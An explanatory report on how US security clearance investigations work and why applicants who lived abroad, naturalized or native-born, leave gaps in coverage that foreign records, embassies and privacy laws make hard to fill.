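# Background investigations of security clearance applicants who have lived long outside the United States

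## How a US security clearance investigation works

A security clearance is the US government's decision that a person may see classified information. Before an agency grants one, investigators look into the person's past through records and interviews, and a different official then weighs what they found. Investigators rely on people who have known the applicant, such as employers and neighbors, and on institutions that hold records, such as police departments, credit bureaus and schools. When these sources are in another country, an American investigator may have trouble reaching them or may not reach them at all. The part of the applicant's life that investigators confirm from a source other than the applicant is called the investigation's coverage.

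Long residence abroad reduces that coverage for two groups of Americans. Some grew up in another country and later applied for and received citizenship (naturalized citizens). Others were citizens from birth and went abroad to study or work.

### Clearances and access

The three levels of clearance are based on the harm a leak could do. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants published by the research organization RAND, that Confidential covers information whose release could cause damage to national security, Secret covers serious damage, and Top Secret covers "exceptionally grave damage". Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI, is a designation that gives someone with a Top Secret clearance access to particular closed compartments of material, though it is often mistaken for a fourth level. Nuclear work has its own "L" and "Q"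 authorizations, for which the government investigates people much as it does for Secret and Top Secret.

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own; a government agency has to sponsor them for a job that needs one. As Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues note in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (2026), a favorable decision only makes a person eligible, and to read anything classified they must also need that information for their work and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

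### From the questionnaire to the decision

After receiving a conditional job offer, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks about homes, schools, jobs, relatives and foreign contacts, among other things. Applicants for Secret and Top Secret clearances answer the same questions. The investigator then has to confirm the answers, which is more complicated when the applicant has had a complicated life abroad. Applicants may no longer know some of the details, such as the address of a landlord from fifteen years ago. Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to leave nothing blank and, where information is unknown or unobtainable, to say so and explain why. Deliberately omitting information is itself a security concern.

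The SF-86 has a successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, but few people have used it. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes the latest progress of a reform that this council of senior officials launched in 2018. The new form has simpler wording and will eventually fill in some answers from earlier records. In April 2026 the government began an internal rollout, limited to the updates that people file every five years, and it collected a little over 300 forms by the end of June. It plans to use the questionnaire for every kind of vetting by September 2027. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* page still directs new applicants to the SF-86.

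After receiving the form, the sponsoring agency quickly checks the applicant's credit, identity and citizenship and searches federal law enforcement databases. Based on the results, it may issue an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. The full background investigation then begins.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations. DCSA says on its *Personnel Vetting* page that it conducts 95 percent of all federal background investigations, for more than 100 agencies. A few other bodies, including the FBI, also have authority to investigate. Investigators verify what the applicant wrote, search records, talk to people who know the applicant and, if the clearance level requires it, interview the applicant. They are supposed to record both favorable and derogatory information, the official term for anything that counts against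 granting a clearance.

The Performance Accountability Council reported that in the three months to June 2026, high-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret, took an average of 82 days, and moderate-risk ones, which include those for Secret, took 57. Until then the government had published averages for only the fastest 90 percent of cases, and by that measure the high-risk average is 67 days. The two high-risk averages imply that the slowest tenth of cases averaged about seven months. The council gives no separate figure for applicants who have lived abroad. These figures also exclude the time before and after the investigation. The intelligence agencies tell applicants to expect the whole process to take nine to twelve months.

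The investigator hands the file to an adjudicator, the trained official who decides whether the applicant may have access to classified information. DCSA employs the adjudicators for the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), while other agencies generally use their own. This division of labor matters a good deal for people with years abroad. If a foreign university does not reply, the investigator has not found anything against the applicant and passes on the file without the university's information. The adjudicator then decides what the gap means.

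Agencies may add their own requirements. Most do not use the polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies require it for certain jobs and may also require a medical or psychological examination. Agencies also differ in the risks they will accept, so Walsh and colleagues warn that one may tolerate an issue that another will not.

Vetting continues after the decision. Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people every five to ten years. It has largely replaced that practice with continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of databases on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records, along with information from the person's own agency. Cleared people also file an updated questionnaire every five years and must report certain events as they happen. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions,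 at the end of June 2026.

Agencies have already enrolled their staff who hold security clearances in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. The council's *Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts them at the middle of three planned stages, with the last due in fiscal year 2028. Walsh and colleagues write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now in continuous vetting, but the government does not plan to offer it for low-risk jobs until 2027.

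### What "clearly consistent" asks for

In 1994 Congress told the president to set binding procedures for access to classified information. Under the resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Procedures*, an employee may have access only if, after "an appropriate background investigation", the government determines that access is "clearly consistent with the national security interests of the United States". President Clinton set the procedures in Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (White House, 1995). Under the order, an applicant's history must "affirmatively" indicate that the person is loyal to the United States, honest, reliable, discreet and of sound judgment, and that they have no competing allegiance and are not open to coercion. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

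The word "affirmatively" means that the government needs positive grounds for trust, so a file with nothing bad in it can still fall short if it has little good in it. This is nearly the reverse of a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case and a defendant about whom the court knows nothing goes free. Former colleagues, teachers and neighbors who speak well of an applicant provide such grounds. If the investigator can't reach them, she has fewer grounds to offer, through no fault of her own.

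Adjudicators follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, who sets the rules for national security vetting as Security Executive Agent. Its thirteen guidelines cover subjects from debt and drug use to the handling of protected information. Two of them concern other countries. The guideline on foreign influence covers the risk that relatives, contacts or property abroad could currently be used to pressure or sway a person, and the one on foreign preference covers acts that favor another country, such as serving in its military. Under the directive's whole-person concept, the adjudicator carefully weighs favorable and unfavorable information about many parts of a person's life to reach "an affirmative determination that the individual is an acceptable security risk".

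In the same document, the Security Executive Agent concedes that there is "no positive test" for allegiance and offers only negative indicators, such as support for acts against the United States. Positive evidence therefore has to come indirectly, from years of ordinary conduct that somebody else can describe. This is a large part of why coverage matters so much, and why an applicant cannot make up for missing coverage by declaring loyalty.

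In February 2026 the Defense Department sent an applicant a statement of reasons citing foreign influence and foreign preference. The administrative judge Richard Cefola recounts in *ISCR Case No. 25-01308* (2026) that the department wrote that its adjudicators "could not make the preliminary affirmative finding" that access was clearly consistent with the national interest. The department alleged facts that raised concern, but officials did not have to prove that the applicant had betrayed anyone or would. They concluded only that they could not make the required finding. The case concerned foreign ties and preferences, but the same test applies when investigators cannot check an applicant's past.

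The guidelines call for adjudicators to examine "a sufficient period" of a person's life but give no number of years. They also let an agency grant a clearance when the investigation has fallen short of the investigative standards, a separate set of rules, provided the agency records an exception (called a deviation when there is a significant gap in coverage). Under the White House order, agencies may give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to classified information if, among other conditions, they can appropriately investigate the previous ten years of that person's life. The order's section on citizens sets no number of years. It requires "an appropriate investigation", and the investigative standards define what that means.

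### The investigative standards, old and new

The adjudicative guidelines govern the clearance decision. The investigative standards specify which checks investigators must make for each level of clearance and how many years back each check must go, which is called its period of coverage. The government has rewritten the standards several times, and only an older version is public.

Under the 1997 version of the *Investigative Standards for Background Investigations for Access to Classified Information*, amended in 2004, investigations for Confidential and Secret clearances relied almost entirely on records held by national agencies, local police and credit bureaus. For Top Secret and SCI, investigators made a Single Scope Background Investigation, which added interviews with the applicant, supervisors or coworkers, neighbors and other people who knew the applicant. A third standard covered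 reinvestigations at the Top Secret level. The published periods that investigators had to cover mostly ran from three to ten years, depending on the check. For young applicants, investigators could shorten these periods to the time since the applicant's eighteenth birthday, or to two years if that was longer. A childhood abroad could therefore fall outside the required periods, although investigators could go further back to resolve a problem.

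In December 2008, officials approved new standards with three tiers, according to the timeline in *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025), a report from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for workers with security clearances. A 2012 revision superseded those standards and set up five tiers, which also cover federal jobs that involve no classified information. Tier 3 is for Secret clearances and Tier 5 is for Top Secret.

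The 2012 standards are "For Official Use Only". William Henderson, a retired federal investigator who advises applicants, writes in ClearanceJobs that the periods they set run three, five, seven or ten years, or longer, depending on the type of investigation and the particular check. That is close to the 1997 pattern, but it doesn't show which period now applies to which check. The thresholds at which a problem leads to extra inquiries are not public either. Henderson infers from reports he has read that they are lower for Top Secret cases than for Secret ones. He gives 2024 prices of $4,435 for a Tier 5 investigation and $345 for Tier 3, a fair indication of how much more work a Top Secret case takes.

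The replacement has three tiers again: Low, Moderate and High. The table compares it with its predecessors, drawing on the Interior Business Center's *The Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards*. "Public trust" jobs involve no secrets, but misconduct in them could damage government operations or public confidence.

| Position or access | 1997 standards | 2012 tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|
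| Low-risk job, no clearance | Not covered | Tier 1 | Low |
| Moderate-risk public trust | Not covered | Tier 2 | Moderate |
| Confidential, Secret, "L" | Standard A | Tier 3 | Moderate |
| High-risk public trust | Not covered | Tier 4 | High |
| Top Secret, SCI, "Q" | Standard B | Tier 5 | High |

The change had only begun by the middle of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council reported that in April the FBI became the first organization approved to investigate under the new standards and that four more were seeking approval, though elsewhere in the same report it counts two that had already switched. All are due to offer the new investigations by the end of September 2027. DCSA, which does 95 percent of the work, announced in an August 2025 price notice that it would keep selling five-tier investigations through fiscal year 2027, with three-tier ones available to early adopters. Most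 people who apply in late 2026 are therefore very probably still going through a Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigation.

The Interior Business Center's comparison matches jobs to tiers but doesn't say how many years back each check must go under the new model. People outside government who want those numbers have to start from the 1997 text, which is only a guide to current practice.

### The same rules for naturalized and native-born citizens

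Naturalized citizens go through the same clearance process as native-born citizens, according to ClearanceJobs' *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances*. The same form and adjudicative guidelines apply to both groups. Both the 1995 order and the 2017 guidelines state that the government does not discriminate by national origin in these decisions. The 1997 standards included an extra check of citizenship papers for Top Secret cases, but it applied to anyone born outside the United States.

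Applicants investigated under the same rules can still end up with different files. ClearanceJobs correctly adds that naturalized applicants will likely face more questions about foreign influence and foreign preference. Those guidelines deal with a person's ties and loyalties, and whether investigators can confirm the person's past is a separate question. A woman who left her country at twenty-five and now has no family or property there may have no significant foreign ties, but investigators may be unable to check her early life there. An engineer from Ohio who has never lived abroad, but whose wife's parents live in Shanghai, has a past that is easy to confirm and still has a foreign influence problem.

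## What each check loses when the years were spent abroad

Henderson defines scope in ClearanceJobs as the number and type of things investigators do, such as police checks and employment interviews. An investigation's plan sets out its scope and the period each check is meant to cover. Coverage is the part of the applicant's life that a source other than the applicant has actually confirmed. The plan is the same for an applicant who spent ten years in Bangalore as for one who spent them in Boston, but the investigation of the first may end up with much less coverage.

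Coverage always concerns a particular kind of fact at a particular time. Investigators may have good coverage of a man's job in 2018, because his old supervisor now lives in New Jersey, but no coverage of his police record for the same year. Even a genuine diploma or certificate from the applicant counts only once somebody has checked it with the issuer or found an independent record that agrees with it.

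A check can end in four ways. Suppose an applicant says she graduated from a foreign university in 2014. If the registrar finds her degree, the claim is confirmed. If the registrar finds that she enrolled but dropped out, the claim is contradicted. If the registrar searches the right files and finds no trace of her, the result is "not found". If nobody searches the files because the university has closed, ignores the request or is legally barred from answering, the result is "not searchable".

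"Not found" and "not searchable" are easy to confuse because both leave the investigator without a record. Finding no record of a claimed degree counts against the applicant, while finding no criminal conviction counts in the applicant's favor, since an empty search is all a law-abiding person can ever produce. If the records could not be searched, the lack of a record is not evidence either way, for a degree or a conviction.

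### How far back the checks go

The most recent full public list of the periods that the checks cover is in the 1997 *Investigative Standards for Background Investigations for Access to Classified Information*. The government's *Personnel Vetting Policy Index* lists the 2022 standards with the note "To be posted soon", and the amendments to the 2012 standards are partly secret. *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), a memo from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the government's personnel office, dropped the check of draft registration and allowed more interviews by phone and video. Officials blacked out several other changes before releasing the memo.

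The old periods seem to have lasted well beyond 1997. ClearanceJobs' *security clearance investigations process updated* (2011) reports that an earlier five-tier revision kept the existing scope and periods. The SF-86 questionnaire also fits them. Applicants list ten years of addresses, according to DCSA's *SF 86 Guide* (2021), and the 1997 police check also covers ten years. A U.S. Army checklist tells applicants to name people who knew them at their addresses in the past three years, the same period as the 1997 residence check. A copy of the federal regulations on the website CustomsMobile still included the ten-year police rule in August 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the rule stayed in the regulations after investigators had moved to the 2012 standards.

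The new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire suggests that the periods are getting shorter. In the version the U.S. Government published for comment, the basic questions about homes, schools and jobs go back five years. The financial questions went from seven years to five, according to ClearanceJobs. The Federal Register's *Notice of Submission for a New Information Collection Common Form* (2022) says the time covered was generally reduced to support the new investigative standards. However, some questions cover more time than before, and applicants for sensitive jobs also answer follow-up questions on homes, schools, jobs and police records. The period an applicant must report may also differ from the period an investigator must check. The 1997 periods are therefore still the best public basis for working out a Top Secret case in late 2026, though some of them may be too long.

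| Check | 1997 period | US source | Foreign counterpart | Common reason for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place of birth | No limit | State vital records office | Civil registry | Late, missing or destroyed registration |
| Citizenship | No limit | Immigration files or state birth records | None needed | Seldom a gap |
| Education | Most recent or most significant attendance or degree | Registrar, teachers | Registrar, national degree database | School closed or silent; forged diploma |
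| Employment | 7 years | Personnel office, supervisors, coworkers | The same | Company gone; supervisor out of reach |
| References | 7 years | People who know the applicant socially | The same | Investigator cannot meet them or find others through them |
| Residences | 3 years | Neighbors, leases | Neighbors, leases, address registers | Neighbors moved away or unwilling to talk |
| Credit | 7 years | Credit bureaus | Foreign bureaus, central bank registers | No bureau, or partial records |
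| Police records | 10 years | Police and court records | Police certificates, court records | Records closed to outsiders or incomplete |

The 1997 standards say very little about other countries. Investigators must check "all locations" where the applicant has lived, worked or studied for six months or more, and the standards neither exempt foreign locations nor explain how to search them. Older Defense Department rules were more explicit about the limits. Under *32 C.F.R. Appendix A to Part 154*, which dates from 1987, the department's most thorough investigation covered up to fifteen years. But the police checks covered only the fifty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and investigators visited only neighborhoods in the United States. The rules called only for "attempts" to check schools and jobs abroad.

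### Birth, citizenship and education

Investigators can confirm a birth in the United States with the state's vital records office. The foreign counterpart is a civil registry, and the quality of these registries varies greatly. Some countries have registered practically every birth for a century. In others, rural parents often registered a child years later, when a school required papers. In some places, a war destroyed the local archive. On the new questionnaire, applicants who don't know their date of birth give the one they have been using on official documents and mark it as estimated.

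Citizenship is much easier to check, even for someone who grew up abroad, because the American government naturalized the person and kept the file. Under the 1997 standards, investigators verify citizenship directly with the authority that registered it. They also verify the citizenship or legal status of immediate relatives born abroad.

DCSA's *Extra Coverage FIPC Codes*, a list of additions that agencies can order, has separate codes for checking a naturalized citizen's status in immigration files, a birth record in the applicant's state of birth, and the State Department's records of children born abroad to American parents. The list has no code for checking a foreign birth registry. The new questionnaire follows the same pattern. Applicants born in the United States give their mother's name at birth, to help investigators find the birth certificate. Those born elsewhere give only a city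 and country, and naturalized citizens add the number of their naturalization certificate.

Investigators may never be able to check a foreign birth against the original record. They can compare it with the immigration file, but the applicant supplied the birth certificate in that file. If the certificate was false, the later American documents will contain the same error. This matters more for establishing the applicant's identity than for judging their character, since a birth record contains nothing about how they have behaved.

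American registrars routinely confirm degrees, and many colleges use a central service, the National Student Clearinghouse. Some countries have similar services, such as China's national online system for verifying degrees. Elsewhere the investigator depends on a single registrar's office, which may require the graduate's written consent or a fee, or may not reply. The university may also have merged with another or lost its older files. Forged diplomas are another problem, and a forger with a friend in the registrar's office can get a false degree confirmed.

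Under the 1997 standards, investigators need to corroborate only the applicant's most recent or most significant school attendance, degree or diploma, so an immigrant who later earned an American master's degree may have no foreign degree that they must check. They interview teachers or other people at the school only if studying was the applicant's main activity in the past three years. On the new questionnaire, applicants name someone who knew them at each school they attended in the past five years. For an older degree, the basic questions cover the school, dates and type of degree, but applicants don't have to name anyone who knew them there.

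### Jobs, friends and neighbors

Under the 1997 standards, investigators verify every job from the past seven years and interview supervisors or coworkers from each one that lasted six months or more. They also corroborate any period of unemployment longer than sixty days. Abroad, investigators often have more success verifying a job than learning how the applicant behaved in it. A personnel office in Munich may confirm that a man worked there from 2017 to 2021 but decline to say more, out of caution about privacy law. The adjudicator then knows that he held the job, but not whether he was honest or careful with confidential documents, which only people who worked with him can describe.

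Former supervisors and colleagues abroad may be hard to find, especially if the company has failed, and they may have good reasons to refuse an interview. An engineer at a state-owned company in an authoritarian country takes a risk by talking to an American investigator about a former colleague who wants access to American secrets. Even if she agrees, she may say only what her employer would approve of, so an enthusiastic reference from her is weaker evidence than the same words from a former supervisor in Chicago.

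Investigators also have trouble finding character references for years spent abroad. The 1997 standards call for four references, at least two of whom must be developed, meaning that the investigator found them. The applicant lists the others. Developed references are valuable because the applicant did not choose them, but investigators usually find them by asking a coworker or friend who else knew the applicant at the time. An investigator who can't interview the first person doesn't get the second name. An applicant who lived abroad may therefore be able to list several old friends even though the investigator has nobody she can interview to find others.

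The four references should know the applicant socially and together cover at least seven years, but only "to the extent practicable". A file can therefore satisfy the rule on references even if none of them covers several of those years, as long as finding someone who did was impracticable. The standards contain no such phrase for jobs or police records.

For residences, the period is just three years. Investigators confirm each home through neighbors and records such as leases. In theory, addresses are easier to confirm in some other countries than in the United States, which has no general register of them. Germany, for example, requires residents to register where they live. China has long had household registration, but millions of people live far from where they are registered, so a valid registration can still be wrong about where someone actually lived. Even when a register confirms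 an address abroad, an investigator may learn nothing about the person who lived there, such as heavy drinking or unexplained wealth that a neighbor would have noticed.

### Credit and police records

Investigators look at credit because debt can make a person vulnerable to bribery or pressure, and because unpaid bills may reflect poor judgment. American credit bureaus make this check quick and cheap, but they generally have no record of a loan from a bank in Lagos or Seoul, even when the same company also runs a bureau in that country. Many countries have their own bureaus, which usually require the person's consent, and some collect much less than American ones. The Banque de France, for instance, keeps a register of people who have fallen behind on personal loans, but it does not provide a full history of accounts.

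A clean American credit report can therefore mislead. Someone who arrived two years ago will have a short file with no missed payments, but may owe a large sum in the country they left. Under the 1987 rules, investigators interviewed local credit references in places that no credit bureau covered. But the check extended overseas only for military postal addresses, so it did not cover the foreign residence of most people who had lived abroad on their own account.

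The police records check covers the longest period, ten years, and is probably the hardest to replace. In the United States, investigators search FBI files by fingerprint, then check criminal records wherever the applicant has lived, worked or studied for at least six months, and at the current address however short the stay. Abroad, the nearest equivalent is often a police certificate. Many countries issue certificates to the applicant, who then passes them to the investigator. Some countries do not issue them to former residents who were never citizens.

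Certificates also differ in what they leave out. A standard German certificate usually omits a single fine of up to ninety days' income, and many countries remove old convictions after a number of years. Arrests without a conviction often don't appear. Corrupt officials may delete a record for money. An authoritarian government can also record an offense against a political opponent who did nothing Americans would call a crime. The investigator then has a confirmed conviction, and the adjudicator has to decide how much weight to give it.

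A clean result from a poor register is useful, but less so than one from a good register, and an adjudicator who sees only the words "no record" can't tell which kind was searched. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5 in every 100 applicants from some country have a serious conviction. If the register is complete and a search finds nothing, the chance that the applicant has one falls to zero. If the register contains only half of all convictions, 97.5 of the 100 applicants will come back clean on average, and 2.5 of those will have a conviction anyway, a chance of about 2.6 percent. If nobody can search the register, the chance stays at 5 percent.

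The government also has its own files on some people who have lived abroad. Under the 1987 rules, a year or more of private residence abroad since the age of eighteen led to a search of CIA files, and the 1997 standards still allow one where appropriate. A search can reveal contact with a foreign intelligence service, but it will most likely find nothing on an ordinary student or programmer. The CIA had no reason to keep a record of an ordinary life, so an empty result adds almost no coverage of the years abroad.

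### Two applicants in December 2026

How much an applicant loses depends on when they lived abroad. Lena, an invented applicant, grew up abroad, earned her only degree there and worked there until December 2018. She moved to the United States as a permanent resident in January 2019, has worked there ever since and became a citizen in 2024. In mid-December 2026 she applies for a Top Secret clearance.

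A second invented applicant, Mark, applies on the same day. He was born in Oregon and has always been an American citizen, but he left the country at eighteen, earned his degree in Lena's home city and worked there until he returned at the start of December 2023. The table shows how the 1997 periods apply to both applicants.

| Check | Must reach back to | Lena, in the US since January 2019 | Mark, back since December 2023 |
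|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | Birth | Abroad | US |
| Citizenship | When acquired | US | US |
| Education | The one degree | Abroad | Abroad |
| Employment | December 2019 | All US | About 4 of 7 years abroad |
| References | December 2019 | All US | About 4 of 7 years abroad |
| Residences | December 2023 | All US | All US, by two weeks |
| Credit | December 2019 | All US | About 4 of 7 years abroad |
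| Police records | December 2016 | About 2 of 10 years abroad | About 7 of 10 years abroad |

For Lena, the investigator needs foreign sources for her birth, her degree and about two years of police records. Everything else is in the United States, including every job, neighbor and reference that the standards require. Mark's birth and citizenship are simple to confirm and he barely satisfies the residence check, but his years abroad interfere with the other five checks. If he had come home in April 2024, he would have fallen short on residences too.

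If someone has moved only once and has lived in the United States for the last R years, a check that goes back P years loses P minus R of them, or nothing once R is at least P. The five checks with fixed periods add up to 34 years, of which Lena loses 2 and Mark loses 19. Counting a year of credit history as equal to a year of police records is crude, but no reasonable weighting would show the native-born applicant losing less.

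The gaps also depend on when the applicant applies. If Lena had applied in June 2024, soon after becoming a citizen, the checks would have lost about eighteen months of employment, references and credit and four and a half years of police records. A divorce can also lead investigators to look into years they otherwise wouldn't cover. Under the 1997 standards, they verify any divorce in the last ten years and interview the former spouse. If Lena had divorced abroad in 2017, they would have to do both there.

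Both applicants lose less for a Secret clearance, because the 1997 standards require no interviews with references or neighbors at that level and police checks go back only five years. The only record investigators need from abroad for Lena is her birth record. Mark still loses about four of seven years of credit history and two of five years of police records. If the new investigative standards use five years for most checks, as the new questionnaire does for many questions, both applicants would also lose less for a Top Secret clearance. None of Lena's checks that cover a set number of years would reach abroad, and Mark would lose about two years from each of his.

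Recent residence abroad therefore reduces coverage far more than a foreign birth or childhood does. The routine checks cover periods counted back from the application, so each year an applicant lives in the United States moves a year abroad outside those periods. For someone who has just returned, nearly all of the checks are missing a recent year.

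## How investigators seek information in other countries, and how long it takes

If a check covers years that an applicant spent abroad, someone must usually ask for the information in the country where it is held. Investigators call each task, such as interviewing a former supervisor or searching one court's records, a lead. An overseas lead is one that must be carried out in another country. DCSA, whose careers page lists 167 regional and field offices "throughout the United States", depends on other agencies for most work abroad.

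### From assignment to report

An old Department of Defense rule, *32 C.F.R. Appendix I to Part 154*, contains the most detailed public description of an overseas lead. Under this rule, military investigators worked abroad for the Defense Investigative Service, a forerunner of DCSA. The rule covered non-citizens who needed limited access to classified information, and clearance holders about whom new questions had come up. The investigators also routinely handled overseas leads from other cases.

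Suppose an American base in Germany wanted to give limited access to a Canadian engineer who had worked in Germany and Brazil. The base sent a request form and his personal history to the military investigators in the region. The investigators worked out which facts needed checking and wrote a lead sheet, which identified the engineer and listed what each office should do. They kept the German leads and sent the others to a center in Baltimore that managed the cases. The center gave the case a single number, so that reports from several countries would end up in one file, and found someone to follow up the Brazilian leads.

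An investigator in each country then questioned the employer or the police and wrote a report. If the source or local law restricted the release of the information, the investigator had to state this clearly. Once the center had received all the reports, it sent the results to the office that needed them.

Nothing as detailed seems to be public about the current procedure, but the basic steps can't have changed much, since someone in the United States still has to write down what needs checking and someone abroad still has to make the inquiries. According to the old rule, most of the work on a typical case took place in the United States, even when the applicant was overseas.

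### The people who can ask

The State Department probably carries out more overseas leads than any other agency. According to its Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of State’s Security Clearance Process* (2017), State was one of the few agencies with investigators available abroad and "a main provider" of overseas background work for the others. Its regional security officers are special agents who run security at American embassies and consulates. According to an older State Department page, *Personnel Security Background Investigations*, they help with leads for investigations run from the United States and manage investigations of people assigned to their own regions.

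These officers also have many other duties. A State Department recruitment notice lists protecting embassy buildings and staff, overseeing the Marine guards, investigating attempts by foreign spies to recruit Americans, and responding to emergencies. One officer may cover several countries. A request to confirm that an applicant once rented a flat abroad is unlikely to be an officer's most urgent task.

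Nobody has published a count of these leads. The inspector general found that State had failed to charge other agencies for overseas work in fiscal years 2012 through 2015, which may have cost it millions of dollars. The possible size of that loss suggests that State did a fair amount of this work. State began billing the agencies in 2016 but used another agency's price list, because it did not know what its own investigations cost.

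Henderson, the retired investigator, seems to contradict this when he writes in ClearanceJobs that American clearance investigators cannot conduct background investigations in foreign countries, except on US military bases. But the State Department tells candidates in its recruitment notice that its security service conducts overseas investigations for other federal agencies.

Henderson's statement is about the investigators who handle ordinary cases in the United States, most of whom work for DCSA or its contractors. They have no official standing in Germany and can't go to Munich to interview people. The other statement is about regional security officers, who belong to an embassy that the German government has agreed to host and routinely deal with the German police. Henderson adds that embassy staff can make "limited checks" in some allied countries through foreign government agencies.

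Accounts still differ somewhat on how much work gets done abroad. State's word "investigations" could cover anything from a full inquiry into a new embassy employee to one call to a police contact. The inspector general's finding concerns State's share of the work that agencies do abroad, and doesn't measure how much necessary work they never attempt. Henderson's description is probably the better guide for an ordinary applicant. An embassy officer in a friendly country may well check a police record, but is much less likely to find and interview two former colleagues and a neighbor.

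Military investigators are the other main group abroad. Under the old Defense Department rule, the civilian service worked only in the United States and Puerto Rico and asked the armed forces to handle leads everywhere else. The armed forces know most about places where they have bases. According to Henderson, DCSA also sends its own investigators to major bases from time to time, for several weeks each. This works well for a contractor who spent three years at Ramstein Air Base, because his supervisors and neighbors are likely to be Americans on or near the base, but it does little for someone who studied in Heidelberg, an hour away, and never met anyone from the base.

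Investigators now do some interviews by phone and video, but Henderson writes that he has never seen an investigation report that included a phone interview with a reference living in a foreign country. This suggests that such calls are at least rare, though his experience doesn't cover every case. He thinks investigators might be able to call an American citizen who lives abroad.

### Interpol and the government's own files

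Investigators can also send a query through Interpol, which links the police forces of its member countries. These requests go through the US National Central Bureau in Washington. In a 1994 manual section, the State Department described Interpol as an important channel for file checks with foreign police.

Interpol's databases list only people and property that member countries have chosen to report, such as fugitives and stolen passports. A search could show that an applicant is wanted in Argentina, but would not normally show that a court in Lyon fined him for drunk driving. To learn about the fine, the Washington office would have to ask its French counterpart, and the French police would decide whether to answer.

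Some information about life abroad is already in American files. According to the 1987 rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the CIA's files held information on immigrants and on Americans who had traveled overseas since July 1946. The rules called for a search of these files if an applicant had lived abroad privately for a year or had traveled to any country on a special list. For a standard background investigation, they also called for a search if the applicant had spent more than three continuous months abroad in the past five years.

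The same rules called for a check of passport and embassy files if an applicant claimed citizenship through American parents, to see whether the parents had registered the birth. Passport files can also help confirm where an applicant lived. If she renewed her passport at the consulate in Lagos in 2017, for example, that supports her statement that she was living in Nigeria, though it doesn't show what she was doing there. Investigators can make these searches without foreign permission and without revealing anything to anyone outside the government.

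### Why foreign sources may not answer

Officials generally may not carry out official inquiries in another country without its permission. In Switzerland, for example, performing certain official acts for a foreign state without authorization is a crime. Even embassy staff must obey local law, and under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations they are supposed to conduct official business with the host government through its foreign ministry or another agreed ministry. A security officer's relationship with the local police, however strong, depends on the host government's goodwill.

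Foreign institutions usually have no duty to answer an investigator's request. Many countries have treaties to help the United States with criminal cases, but a clearance investigation is not a criminal case. An American agency can't compel a university in Chile to search its files, and a busy registrar there can set the request aside for months without breaking any rule.

Privacy law is another obstacle, though investigators can sometimes overcome it. In the European Union, an organization needs a legal basis to disclose someone's personal data. American applicants sign a general release with their questionnaire, but a French employer's lawyer may doubt that a broad form in English counts as valid consent under European law. A short letter in French from the applicant, naming the employer and the records, might be enough. Such a letter would not help with a police force whose rules forbid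 giving records to foreign agencies.

In China, organizations may not give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It's unclear whether a clearance investigation counts as law enforcement, but a Chinese registrar has good reason to refuse a request for records rather than risk breaking the law.

Asking foreign police to confirm an applicant's past could also increase the risk of foreign influence. To search a register, the police need at least a name and date of birth, and they can see that the request comes from the American government. They may guess that the applicant is about to get access to secrets. If the applicant's parents still live in that country, its intelligence service then has a reason to take an interest in them.

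Witnesses in authoritarian countries run a risk by meeting an investigator, since they may have to explain the meeting to the security police afterwards. An investigator may therefore be right not to pursue such a lead. The government's caution then leaves a gap in the file that the applicant did nothing to cause.

### A close ally and an adversary

An American who spent four years at a British university is easier to investigate than an otherwise similar American who spent four years at a university in Novosibirsk. In Britain, the embassy in London can ask British agencies for help without putting anyone in danger, and the university can confirm the degree. There are also American bases in England, where someone who knew the applicant may work.

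Even so, investigators may learn little. Henderson describes several clients who wanted government jobs in AI policy or safety, all native-born Americans who had gone to Britain to study at Oxford and had spent the past four to five years there. He counts most of that time as having no coverage at all, even though Britain is about as close an ally as the United States has. That may be too pessimistic, since he also writes that embassies can make limited checks in some allied countries. But a clean police record and a confirmed degree leave out most of what an investigator wants to know about a person's character, and the alliance gives DCSA investigators no way to interview the applicant's old housemates.

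For the applicant from Novosibirsk, investigators must first decide whether to ask questions there at all. The American embassy in Moscow has staff who can investigate. ClearanceJobs' *RSO Security Assistant*, a job notice, describes a position in the embassy's security office that involves liaison with local police and interviews in Russian. But those interviews are with people who want to work for the embassy as contractors, so they have come by choice and expect questions.

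Asking the Russian police about a clearance applicant would tell a government that wants American secrets who might get access to them. Any answer would be hard to trust, because the Russian authorities could report a clean record for someone they hoped to use or invent an offense for someone they wanted to keep out. The embassy would probably not pursue most such leads. Investigators would then have only American files and whatever they could find outside Russia.

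In most countries, investigators can get information more easily than in Russia but less easily than in Britain. In Brazil or Ghana, for instance, a request is unlikely to put anyone in danger, but the result may depend on whether the embassy has a good contact and whether the records are in order.

### Why one slow lead can delay the whole file

An investigation is complete only when the last lead is finished, so its length depends on the slowest one. Suppose a file has 20 domestic leads, each with a 98 percent chance of being finished within 60 days, and that each lead's timing is independent of the others. The chance that all 20 are finished by then is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent. Adding one overseas lead with a 50 percent chance of being finished within 60 days lowers the chance that the whole file is ready to about 33 percent.

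The former Defense Department rule set a target of 50 calendar days for overseas leads in cases of limited access for non-citizens, and 30 days for leads about people who were already cleared. Investigators who couldn't meet the target had to report what they had found so far and estimate when they would finish. These targets do not show how long such leads actually took then or how long they take now.

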